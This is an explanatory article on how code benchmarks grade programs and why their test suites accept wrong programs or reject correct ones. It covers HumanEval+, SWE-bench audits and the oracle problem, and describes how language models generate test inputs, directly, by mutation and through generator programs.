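# Language models as writers of test cases for code benchmarks, and the problem of wrong expected outputs

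## Test cases, expected outputs and reference solutions

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. To score a program, software runs it on prepared inputs and compares its outputs with stored answers. People wrote the inputs and answers for early benchmarks by hand, which was slow and left many problems with only a few tests, so benchmark builders now have language models propose more. Models can easily produce inputs but are much less reliable at giving the correct answer for each one, and a wrong stored answer causes correct programs to fail.

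### How a benchmark grades a program

The model receives a problem statement in ordinary language, often with an example or two, and writes a program. The grading software runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty or malicious code can do no harm. The *test input* is the data given to the program in one test, and the *expected output* is the stored answer that the software compares with the program's result. Together they make a *test case*, and all the test cases for one problem make its *test suite*. A program usually has to pass every test case to solve the problem. The model's prompt normally doesn't include the test suite. Programming contests also hide tests from competitors, who learn whether they passed them all but not always what went wrong.

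Code benchmarks used to score a program by comparing its text with a reference solution, but now they run it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected to comparing text because very different programs can do the same job. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than programs that behaved exactly like the reference solution. They instead judged programs by "functional correctness", which in practice means passing the tests, although a program can pass the tests and still be wrong.

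The usual score is pass@1. Chen and colleagues draw *n* programs from the model for each problem and count the *c* that pass. From these they estimate pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that a random draw of *k* programs contains only failures. For *k* = 1 it equals (*n* − *c*)/*n*, so the bracket equals *c*/*n*. Pass@1 is therefore the share of programs that pass, averaged over the problems. If 50 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 for that problem is 25%.

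### The benchmarks that recur

HumanEval, introduced by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written problems, each solved with one short Python function. OpenAI's Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% on it in 2021. MBPP, from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), has 974 similar problems, each with three tests, all of which the model saw in its prompt in the original experiments. By September 2025 the best models scored above 90% on both benchmarks, according to *AetherCode* (2025), a ByteDance paper that presents a harder benchmark. With 164 problems, one faulty test suite can change a model's HumanEval score by 0.6 of a point, which matters more when the best models have less than ten points left to gain.

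Contest problems are longer, and the program has to read text and print text within limits on time and memory. Several benchmarks draw on Codeforces and AtCoder, two websites that hold programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) released CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems, alongside AlphaCode, a system for solving them.

Repository tasks come from working software. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 of them from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request with the project's code, and the model has to write a change that resolves it. The tests came with the developers' own fix, and at least one of them must fail before the fix and pass after it. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a model's change must pass these tests and also keep the project's older tests passing. That paper used SWE-bench Verified, a subset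 of 500 tasks that people checked for clear statements and reliable tests. Newer related benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro have longer and harder tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). A repository test is code rather than a stored pair of input and expected output, but it also sets up a situation and specifies the correct result.

### One problem worked through

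In problem 58 of HumanEval the task is to return the sorted unique common elements of two lists. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] the answer is [2, 3]. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, went looking for wrong programs that HumanEval accepts, and one of their finds was ChatGPT's solution to this problem. The poster by Liu and colleagues prints the code. With a shorter variable name, its working lines are:

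```python
shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
shared.sort()
return list(set(shared))
```

The first line finds the common elements and the second sorts them. The third converts the sorted list to a set and back, which is unnecessary because no duplicates remain, and can undo the sorting because a Python set does not preserve order. HumanEval also supplies a *reference solution* for each problem, a program that its authors believed was correct. Papers also call it the ground-truth, canonical or oracle solution. The reference solution for problem 58 sorts last, so its output stays in order.

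The copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has four tests for this problem. The table lists them, followed by the input that Liu and colleagues used to expose the mistake.

| First list | Second list | Expected output | ChatGPT's program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven numbers | seven numbers | [1, 5, 653] | [1, 5, 653] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
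| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The program passes the four original tests by luck, because none of their inputs produces a set whose internal order differs from the sorted one. In the standard Python interpreter, a set this small has eight slots, and a whole number goes first to the slot that matches its remainder on division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in ascending order, but 8 leaves a remainder of 0 and comes out ahead of 1 and 6. Two of the four tests also appear as examples in the problem statement, so only two were new to the model.

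### How the two halves fail

The fifth test catches the mistake because its input triggers the mistake and its expected output is correct. A test can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

A test input can be weak or illegal. The pair [2, 3, 4] and [2, 3, 4] is legal and its expected output is easy to state, but it is weak because ChatGPT's faulty program passes it. A weak input adds a little running time but does no other harm, and the remedy is to add a better one. An illegal input is worse. If both lists are [1, "a"], the reference solution crashes because Python cannot order a number and a string. Another programmer's solution might compare everything as text and return an answer. The problem statement does not mention mixed lists, so neither behavior is a mistake, and a test that requires one of them is arbitrary.

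A good input can still be stored with a wrong expected output. If someone mistook ChatGPT's program for a reference solution and ran it with [6, 8, 1] as both arguments, they would store [8, 1, 6] as the expected output. ChatGPT's program would then pass, and every correct program would fail. Adding good test cases cannot fix this, because a program has to pass all of them.

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) represent a test as a pair (*x*, *y*) of input and expected output. They point out that running programs on a test is informative only if *x* is a valid input under the specification and *y* is the correct output. A test that fails either condition still produces passes and failures that look just like those of a sound test.

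### False acceptance, false rejection and their rates

A *false acceptance* occurs when a wrong program passes the suite, usually because the inputs are weak. This inflates the model's score. A *false rejection* occurs when a correct program fails the suite. Wrong expected outputs and illegal inputs cause false rejections, which lower the score.

To measure both, a builder collects programs that are already known to be correct or wrong and runs the suite on them. *AetherCode* treats the suite as a classifier that sorts programs into two piles, and scores it with two rates:

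$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs that pass}}{\text{all correct programs}}$$

$$\text{true negative rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that fail}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

False rejections lower the true positive rate, and false acceptances lower the true negative rate. Liang and colleagues call the true positive rate fidelity and the true negative rate the kill rate. A test *kills* a wrong program when the program fails it.

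The figures below are invented. They show possible results from running five test suites on the same ten correct and ten wrong programs. The last column is the share of all twenty programs that pass, which should be 50%.

| Suite | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that fail | True positive rate | True negative rate | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests at all | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
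| Four easy tests | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Easy tests plus revealing inputs | 10 | 9 | 100% | 90% | 55% |
| The same plus one illegal input | 7 | 9 | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Absurd expected outputs | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Neither rate is meaningful on its own. If the expected output for every input in problem 58 were the same unrelated word, the suite would reject every wrong program, along with every correct one. An empty suite has the opposite defect, with a perfect true positive rate but no ability to reject anything. Liang and colleagues likewise call the kill rate meaningless without fidelity.

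When a program must pass every test, adding a test can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse. As a suite grows, its true negative rate can therefore never fall, and its true positive rate can never rise. Measuring only the true negative rate is misleading because it never gives a builder a reason to remove a bad test.

The true positive and true negative rates measure a test suite only against the programs in the collection. If all ten wrong programs crash on an empty list, one test with an empty list gives a true negative rate of 100% but may still miss the next model's mistakes. *AetherCode* reached 100% on both rates, using more than 30,000 human-written programs with at least five correct and twenty wrong ones per problem. Some problems had fewer than fifty wrong programs, too few for a perfect rate to be strong evidence, so experienced contest problem-setters also reviewed the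 suites by hand.

The term "false positive rate" can mislead here. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* calls a false acceptance a "false positive", as many papers do, but its "false positive rate" is the share of wrong programs among those that *pass*. With the four easy tests in the table, 16 programs pass and 6 of them are wrong, so this rate is 37.5%, even though the suite accepts 60% of the wrong programs. The rate also depends on how often the model writes wrong programs, as well as on the weakness of the tests. If the same suite were run on ten correct programs and ninety wrong ones, it would pass 10 correct and 54 wrong, and the rate would rise to 84%.

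### The oracle problem

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right output. Software engineers call whatever decides the right output an *oracle*. It can be a person, a model, a reference solution or a *checker*, a program that judges whether an output is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a program's correct behavior from incorrect behavior on a given input. Inventing an input is easy, but knowing the correct output generally requires solving the programming problem.

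The Codeforces problem Backspace shows how much harder it can be to produce an expected output than an input. Given two strings of letters, the program must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. For "ababa" and "ba", a person can quickly see that the answer is yes, but the strings may be 100,000 letters long. A few lines of code can generate random strings of that length, while working out the answer by hand is impractical.

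Barr and colleagues report that nearly four decades of research on generating inputs automatically had brought many advances, but none dealt with checking the outputs. They compare real oracles with an imagined "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. An expected output is an oracle for a single input. If the expected output for two copies of [6, 8, 1] is [8, 1, 6], the oracle is neither sound nor complete, since it accepts the wrong list and rejects the right one. The four original tests of problem 58, by contrast, give correct verdicts on their own inputs, and the suite accepts a wrong program only because it lacks the input that would reveal the error.

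Some oracles take almost no effort to create. For example, a crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program was meant to do. But checking for crashes would not catch the fault in ChatGPT's program, which runs without crashing and returns the right elements in the wrong order. Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic oracle is good enough, the last resort is to have a person check the output, which is expensive.

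Code benchmark problems usually come with a reference solution, which most software testers lack. Liu and colleagues used these solutions to extend HumanEval, whose suites averaged fewer than ten tests per problem. They ran the model's program *f* and the reference solution *gt* on each new input *x* and required that *f*(*x*) = *gt*(*x*), so no one had to state an expected output. Checking one program per problem is far less work than checking one answer per test, but it is still necessary. Liu and colleagues found defects in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

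## Why benchmark test suites accept wrong programs

Most benchmark suites contain few tests, and those tests mostly use ordinary inputs, so they often miss the input that would expose a mistake in a program. Adding tests helps, but the choice of inputs matters more than the number of tests.

### Few tests, and ordinary ones

HumanEval has few tests because people wrote them by hand. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 per problem and a median of 7. Four of the problems, such as adding two numbers, have over 100 tests each because their tests compare the program with the reference solution on random inputs. Without these four problems, the average is 7.3. MBPP has only three tests per problem.

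Contest sites have much larger suites but share little of them. AtCoder stopped publishing its tests for new contests in December 2024, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, so nobody outside the site can copy a full-size test for a problem such as Backspace. That is a serious loss because large inputs expose slow programs.

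Benchmark builders make their own tests for contest problems, and these are often weaker than the official ones. Ma and colleagues submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench, a contest benchmark with automatically generated tests, to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Official suites also accept some wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that AtCoder had accepted.

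Problem 44 of HumanEval shows what happens when authors test only the ordinary case. The task is to write a number in another base, so that 8 in base 3 becomes "22". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, print a solution by GPT-3.5. With the variables renamed and one line split in two, it works like this:

```python
def to_base(number, base):
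    digits = ""
    while number > 0:
        digits = str(number % base) + digits
        number = number // base
    return digits
```

The loop collects digits until the number reaches 0, so if the number is 0 to begin with, the loop never starts and the function returns an empty string instead of "0". Zero is a *boundary case*, an input at the edge of what the problem allows, and no HumanEval test for this problem uses it. Wang and colleagues read the programs that six models wrote for HumanEval and found 19 that were wrong but had passed the tests.

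### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

In 2023 Liu and colleagues measured how much this mattered. Their extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with an average of 764.1 tests each. ChatGPT proposed about 30 inputs per problem, and a program altered those to make many more. To avoid rejecting correct programs, Liu and colleagues also replaced the faulty reference solutions, and for 83 problems they wrote down by hand which inputs are legal.

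They ran 26 models on both versions, and nearly every score fell. The table gives results for five models that each wrote one program per problem. WizardCoder and Phind in the table are versions of the open model CodeLlama that other developers had trained further. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost, of 164 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
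| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 | 13.8% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 | 13.3% |
| WizardCoder | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 | 11.7% |
| Phind | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 | 6.0% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 | 23.1% |

The paper's main result is that scores fell by "up-to 19.3-28.9%". These are relative falls, not percentage points. The lower figure is the largest fall in pass@1 when models wrote many programs per problem, and the higher one is the largest fall in pass@100. Reading relative falls as points can be misleading. For example, InCoder's score fell by 23.1%, but that was only 3.7 points, or six problems. GPT-4 lost more than three times as many problems but had a smaller relative fall.

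The relative fall in pass rate is still useful because it is the share of accepted programs that the larger suite rejects. HumanEval accepted 145 of GPT-4's programs, and 20 of those, about one in seven, failed HumanEval+.

The extra tests also changed the order of the models. ChatGPT and WizardCoder had tied on HumanEval, with Phind slightly behind. On HumanEval+, Phind came first of the three and ChatGPT last. Liu and colleagues conclude that weak tests can rank models wrongly. Their evidence is stronger for Phind than for WizardCoder, which beat ChatGPT by only two problems on HumanEval+. In a second comparison, where models wrote 200 programs per problem, WizardCoder scored well below ChatGPT on both suites, at 61.6% against 69.4% on HumanEval and 54.5% against 62.5% on HumanEval+. Phind led ChatGPT by 2.2 points on HumanEval and 4.5 on HumanEval+. This comparison slightly favors WizardCoder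 and Phind, the two open models, because Liu and colleagues reported each one's best result from four randomness settings but tried ChatGPT at only one.

### Coverage, mutants and the tests that matter

Running 764 tests for every program is slow, so Liu and colleagues looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as many wrong programs. They listed things the full suite achieves, such as running a certain part of the program, and used an algorithm to pick as few tests as it could while still achieving everything on the list. The subset depends on what is on the list, and they tried three different lists.

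The first was *branch coverage*, the share of a program's branches that the tests run. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as an "if". For example, a program might print "adult" if an age is at least 18 and "child" otherwise. Testing it with the ages 10 and 40 gives full branch coverage. But if a programmer had written "more than 18" by mistake, the program would still pass both tests, because it gives the wrong answer only for age 18.

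The second was killing *mutants*. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with one small error added on purpose, such as "more than" in place of "at least". A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the share of mutants killed measures how well the suite detects small errors. Tests with the ages 10 and 40 don't kill this mutant, so a builder who checks mutants, and not only coverage, learns that the suite needs another test.

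The third criterion for choosing tests was whether they caught wrong programs written by other models. When choosing tests to evaluate GPT-4, for example, Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4's own wrong programs so that the suite would not be fitted to the model being evaluated.

The table shows the resulting scores for three models. Each reduced suite includes the original HumanEval tests, and the number of tests differs slightly between models.

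| Tests | Average number | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% | 34.1% |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Chosen to kill mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 32.9% |
| Chosen to kill other models' programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| Chosen for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

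Adding six or seven well-chosen tests per problem lowers GPT-4's score by 10.4 points, and adding the other 748 lowers it by 1.8 more. The suite chosen for code coverage and the suite chosen to catch mutants are almost the same size, but the mutant suite lowers GPT-4's score by more than twice as much. For some weaker models, there was little or no difference between the scores on the two suites.

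Coverage does little to expose wrong programs because a faulty line can run and still give the right output. ChatGPT's program for problem 58, which asks for a sorted list of common elements, has no branches, so any test runs every line, yet four tests missed the mistake. Coverage can help when a correct program treats a special case separately. Wang and colleagues' corrected program for problem 44 has its own branch for zero, so covering that branch requires a test with zero as the input.

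Earlier studies of ordinary software found that a test suite's coverage is only weakly linked to its effectiveness, and that killing mutants is linked to finding real faults. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark with audited suites, therefore reports mutation results rather than coverage. Its audit had found 59 suites that a wrong program could pass.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the other models' wrong programs were the best guide for choosing tests, probably because different models often fail on the same inputs. But a builder must already have such programs and a large pool of tests to run them on. The 16-test suite was selected from the 764-test suite, so the result does not show that anyone could have written those 16 tests at the start.

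### Rare mistakes and random inputs

Random inputs are the cheapest way to enlarge a suite, and simple arithmetic shows their limits. Suppose a program fails on one in every 1,000 of the inputs that a generator produces. If the tests are independent random draws, the chance that *n* of them all miss the bug is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{n}$$

If a wrong program fails on one in 1,000 inputs, ten randomly chosen tests will miss the bug 99% of the time, and 1,000 tests will still miss it 37% of the time. A benchmark builder needs about 3,000 tests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

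Many bugs are far rarer than that. If a generator for problem 44 drew whole numbers evenly from 0 to 999,999,999, each test would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being zero. A thousand tests would almost certainly miss the empty-string bug, though someone who thought to test zero would find it with one test.

Ma and colleagues observed the effect on contest problems, using wrong programs that people had submitted. On their AtCoder problems, 100 random tests per problem rejected 82.85% of the wrong programs, but they rejected every wrong program for only 21.89% of the problems. The researchers then had a model study people's correct and failed solutions and design tests around the differences. With 50 of these tests per problem, the figures rose to 93.81% and 41.33%.

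They explain the weak showing of random tests by overlap: a second random input tends to expose the same mistakes as the first. In their model, *n* tests whose results have an average correlation of *ρ* are worth only as many independent tests as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

However large *n* becomes, the tests are equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent ones. If a single test exposes a mistake with average probability *p*, the share of mistakes found levels off near 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*). For example, if *p* is 5% and *ρ* is 0.1, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to ten independent ones and finds about 40% of the mistakes.

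This model is an approximation and should not be taken literally for a single program. A generator that can produce a revealing input will eventually do so, but that may take far more inputs than anyone can run, and some generators cannot produce one. The measured curves do level off below 100%, as the model predicts.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which random inputs look varied but are all of the wrong kind. The task is to add up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. Every node except the root is linked to one parent, and each link has a length. A fast program works down from the root and finds each node's distance by adding the length of its link to its parent's distance. A slow program walks from each node up to the root, which takes roughly *n* × *d* steps for *n* nodes and a tree of depth *d*.

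The depth of a random tree grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For 100,000 nodes, the base-2 logarithm is about 17, so the slow program needs roughly two million steps and easily finishes in time. A chain, in which each node is the child of the one before, exposes the slow program because the walks add up to about five billion steps and it runs out of time.

A random generator is very unlikely to make a chain. If it attaches each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one, a tree of ten nodes has a 1 in 362,880 chance of being a chain. Someone who has the slow program in mind can generate a chain of any length with a couple of lines of code.

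### Wrong programs and slow programs

The slow tree program gives the right answer too late. Contest rules count this as a failure, but it is a different fault from giving a wrong answer, and figures for the two are easy to confuse. The AlphaCode researchers counted them separately in 2022. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand. In the table, APPS is an earlier collection of coding problems, and the last column is the difference between the two before it.

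| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow | Correct but slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% | – | – |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests as released | 203.7 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

These are shares of the programs that *passed*. HumanEval has no figure for slow programs because most of its problems set no time limit. APPS had more than twice as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet twice the share of wrong programs. The comparison is rough because APPS problems are harder and the researchers drew 10,000 programs per problem for APPS against 200 for HumanEval, which gave wrong programs more chances to pass. They also point out that some problems can have few tests even when the average is high, and that many tests may check similar cases.

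Two changes cut the false positive rate in CodeContests from 62% to 4%. The researchers made new tests by slightly altering existing inputs, and they dropped from the evaluation sets any problem that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. In Backspace, for example, a program that always printed "YES" would pass if every expected output were "YES". With only 50 programs per dataset, 4% means two programs, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%.

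The extra tests did much less about slow programs. Their share of accepted programs rose from 26% to 42%, partly because many wrong programs had been removed. The number of slow programs for every good one fell from about two to somewhat fewer than one. The tests were probably less effective against slow programs because of how they were made. Codeforces hides its long tests, so the researchers started from short inputs, and changing a number or swapping two letters does not make an input longer.

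He et al. later quoted the 46% as the share of accepted programs that were correct but too slow. That share is 42%, because the 46% includes the 4% that were wrong.

### Weak tests in working software

Repository benchmarks take their tests from developers, who wrote them to confirm that one particular fix works. But a benchmark needs tests that reject every wrong fix a model might come up with. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for SWE-bench tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes.

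One such task, from the Python charting library seaborn, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of its two columns of data, x and y. In the original test, values are missing from the same rows of both columns. An IBM system wrote a patch, or code change, that discards missing values from each column separately. The patch passed the test because both columns shrank equally, but if only x has a gap, the columns end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

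To find cases like this, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new tests for each task and ran them on both the developers' fix and the patches that had already passed. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers judged by hand whether the original tests were at fault. They found insufficient tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Among the accepted patches for those tasks, 170 of 599 were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified. The 93 professional developers who had screened Verified were looking mainly for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, and even experts find it hard to see which test is missing.

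Yu and colleagues improved the tests and repaired the software that reads test results from the log, which had been misreading some of them. Together, these corrections changed 18 of the 44 places in the Lite ranking and 11 of the 45 in Verified. The top two systems on Verified both fell to 53.6%, Amazon's from 55% and devlo from 54.2%.

The count of 26 tasks was far too low. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, exposed wrong patches for 251 of the 500 Verified tasks. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (about 20%) from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. When run on the same patches, the *UTBoost* tests exposed wrong ones for only 10 tasks.

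The follow-up also supports the results on coverage and mutants. Tests that GPT-5 wrote from the bug report, the developers' fix and the original tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised the number only to 198. The researchers then had the model write complete, plausible but wrong fixes as mutants and add tests to kill them, which raised the number to 251.

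Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and their coauthors found that some of their new tests in 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' own fix, and they had to correct those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate of wrong patches among those accepted for Verified. One AI agent examined each accepted patch and wrote tests for requirements the patch might violate. The study kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent discarded any that required more than the task description did. By this stricter standard, 61 of 805 accepted patches were wrong, or 7.6%. The two studies tested different systems, so the gap between 7.6% and 20% is not all due to the standard. But whether a patch counts as wrong depends partly on what a reader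 thinks a short bug report requires, and in *TestJack* language models made that judgment.

Newer benchmarks have this problem too. DeepSWE's builders wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones, but Yao and colleagues still rejected 43.5% of the accepted patches. Across five benchmarks, they rejected 34.4% of 4,487 accepted results, though well over half of these results came from DeepSWE.

Errors of this size matter most when scores are high and close together. In September 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 97.00% and the third best was 96.20%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). That is a difference of four tasks. If 7.6% of the leader's accepted patches were wrong, its score would include about 37 tasks it hadn't solved.

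## How language models propose test inputs

A language model can write test inputs in full, or write a few for an ordinary program to alter. It can also write a generator program, which prints a new input each time it runs, or work as a coding agent that runs its own tests and revises them. In most of these systems, the model supplies only the inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Generator programs usually expose more wrong programs than inputs the model writes directly. Agents have done better still, but they cost more to run.

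### Writing inputs directly

The simplest method is to give the model the problem statement and ask for inputs. This was one step in how He and colleagues built HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 contest problems with model-made tests. They asked GPT-4o for ten inputs of up to 300 characters each, similar to the examples in the statement. In one problem, the program must find how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn a number *n* into a number *m*, or output −1 if it can't be done. GPT-4o's inputs include "42 42", where the answer is 0, and "48 72", where the answer is −1 because 72 is one and a half times 48.

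Short inputs can catch real mistakes. In one AtCoder problem, a program must find the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string without overlapping itself. Xie and colleagues found an accepted solution that outputs 0 instead of 1 for the string "aa".

Models can also write inputs whose content must follow a rule. Some problems allow only palindromes, which read the same in both directions. A random string of ten lowercase letters is a palindrome about once in 12 million tries, whereas a model can write "racecar". Liu and colleagues give palindromes as an example of a rule that can be extremely hard for traditional input generators to satisfy.

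The main limit on writing test inputs directly is length. A tree with a million vertices takes 999,999 lines of two numbers each, or about 14 million characters. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives million-node graphs as an example of what models cannot write well directly, because their output is limited in length and because they may break a complicated rule.

Some models try to get around the limit and produce useless output. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows an answer in which the model filled a data field with Python code instead of the test input itself. The code would have built an input of several hundred thousand lines.

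Luo and colleagues also found that many models, when asked for tests, return a solution to the problem instead. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, did this most often, in 74% of its outputs when asked for inputs and expected outputs and in 60% when asked for inputs and candidate solutions. So few usable tests remained that they left it out of their main results. They suspect that training data contains few examples of test writing, and that training on long chains of reasoning weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

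### Seeds and mutation

Asking a large model for every input is slow and expensive. EvalPlus, the system that Liu and colleagues built to make HumanEval+, therefore uses ChatGPT only to produce a starting set of about 30 inputs, called *seeds*. The prompt contains the problem's reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to produce interesting new ones. The solution shows what the code is meant to do, and the existing inputs show what form an input takes.

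An ordinary program then makes about 1,000 more by *type-aware mutation*, which works in a loop:

1. Pick a random input from the pool, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Change it in a way that suits its type. A number goes up or down by 1. A list loses, repeats, gains or changes an item, and a string loses, repeats or changes a part.
3. If the new input is legal, add it to the pool, and start again.

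The program also collects values from earlier inputs and reuses them in later changes. The table shows how this could expose ChatGPT's faulty solution to problem 58, which should return the sorted common elements of two lists. The sequence is invented, but EvalPlus can make each change in it.

| Change | First list | Second list | Correct output | ChatGPT's program returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
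| None (seed) | [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| Repeat the last item of the second list | [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| Add 1 to the first item of the first list | [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4, 4] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| Replace a 4 in the second list with an 8 seen earlier | [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 8, 4] | [2, 3, 8] | [8, 2, 3] |

Mutation takes so little compute that it can try hundreds of small variations, and one of them happened to put 8 among the common elements. No step involved any insight into the mistake. HumanEval+ has a median of 982.5 tests per problem, though one problem has only 12.

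Mutation keeps an input's type but can break other rules the input must follow. Removing the first letter of "level" leaves "evel", which is still a string but no longer a palindrome. EvalPlus discards such inputs only if someone has written down the rule they break. Mutated inputs also stay close to their seeds in size and structure. That suits HumanEval's short functions, but a contest problem may allow a list of 100,000 numbers, and a list that grows by one item at a time takes many mutations to reach that size.

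### Generator programs

When a model writes a program to generate the test input, the input's length is not limited by how much text the model can write. The model still has to work out the rules for a legal input and express them as code.

HardTests combines test inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly with three kinds produced by generators that GPT-4o also wrote. The average cost was $0.23 per problem.

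| Kind of input | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The inputs themselves | 10 |
| By range | A function that draws random values within the stated limits | 20 |
| By output category | A function for each type of answer, such as "yes" and "no" | 10 per category |
| Aimed at flawed solutions | A function for each situation in which a plausible but flawed solution would fail | 10 per situation |

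A problem gets inputs by range or by output category, never both. The multiplication problem shows why categories matter. If every legal pair of numbers up to 500 million were equally likely, only about one pair in 80 million would have an answer other than −1. A program that always printed −1 would pass every random test. The following generator uses categories instead, and adds a function aimed at slow solutions:

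```python
import random

LIMIT = 500_000_000

def possible():
    n = random.randint(1, 10_000)
    m = n
    for _ in range(random.randint(0, 20)):
        factor = random.choice([2, 3])
        if m * factor <= LIMIT:
            m *= factor
    return f"{n} {m}"

def impossible():
    n = random.randint(1, LIMIT // 5)
    return f"{n} {5 * n}"

def small_to_large():
    n = random.randint(1, 5)
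    m = random.randint(400_000_000, LIMIT)
    return f"{n} {m}"
```

The first function starts from *n* and multiplies, so an answer always exists. The second sets *m* to five times *n*, which can't be reached by multiplying by 2 and 3. The third tests solutions that try both multiplications at every step. Such a search ends almost at once when *m* is only a few times *n*, but takes millions of steps to get from 1 to 500 million.

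GPT-4o's function for the impossible case has two weaknesses. It draws *n* and *m* at random and then adds 1 to *m* until *m* is not a multiple of *n*. If *n* is 1, the loop never ends, because every whole number is a multiple of 1. The function also never produces a pair such as *n* = 1 and *m* = 5, where *m* is a multiple of *n* but the answer is still −1. A faulty program that checked only whether *m* is a multiple of *n* would therefore pass every test from this function. GPT-4o's function for slow solutions happens to produce such pairs, because its small values of *n* often divide *m*.

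In their prompt, He and colleagues told the model not to use loops that retry until an input is legal, and recommended building the input so that it must be legal. One of their examples is a problem about sticks that cannot form a polygon, which means that the longest stick is at least as long as all the others combined. Random lengths almost never satisfy this, so the generator should choose the longest stick first, choose a total no greater than that length for the rest, and divide the total among them.

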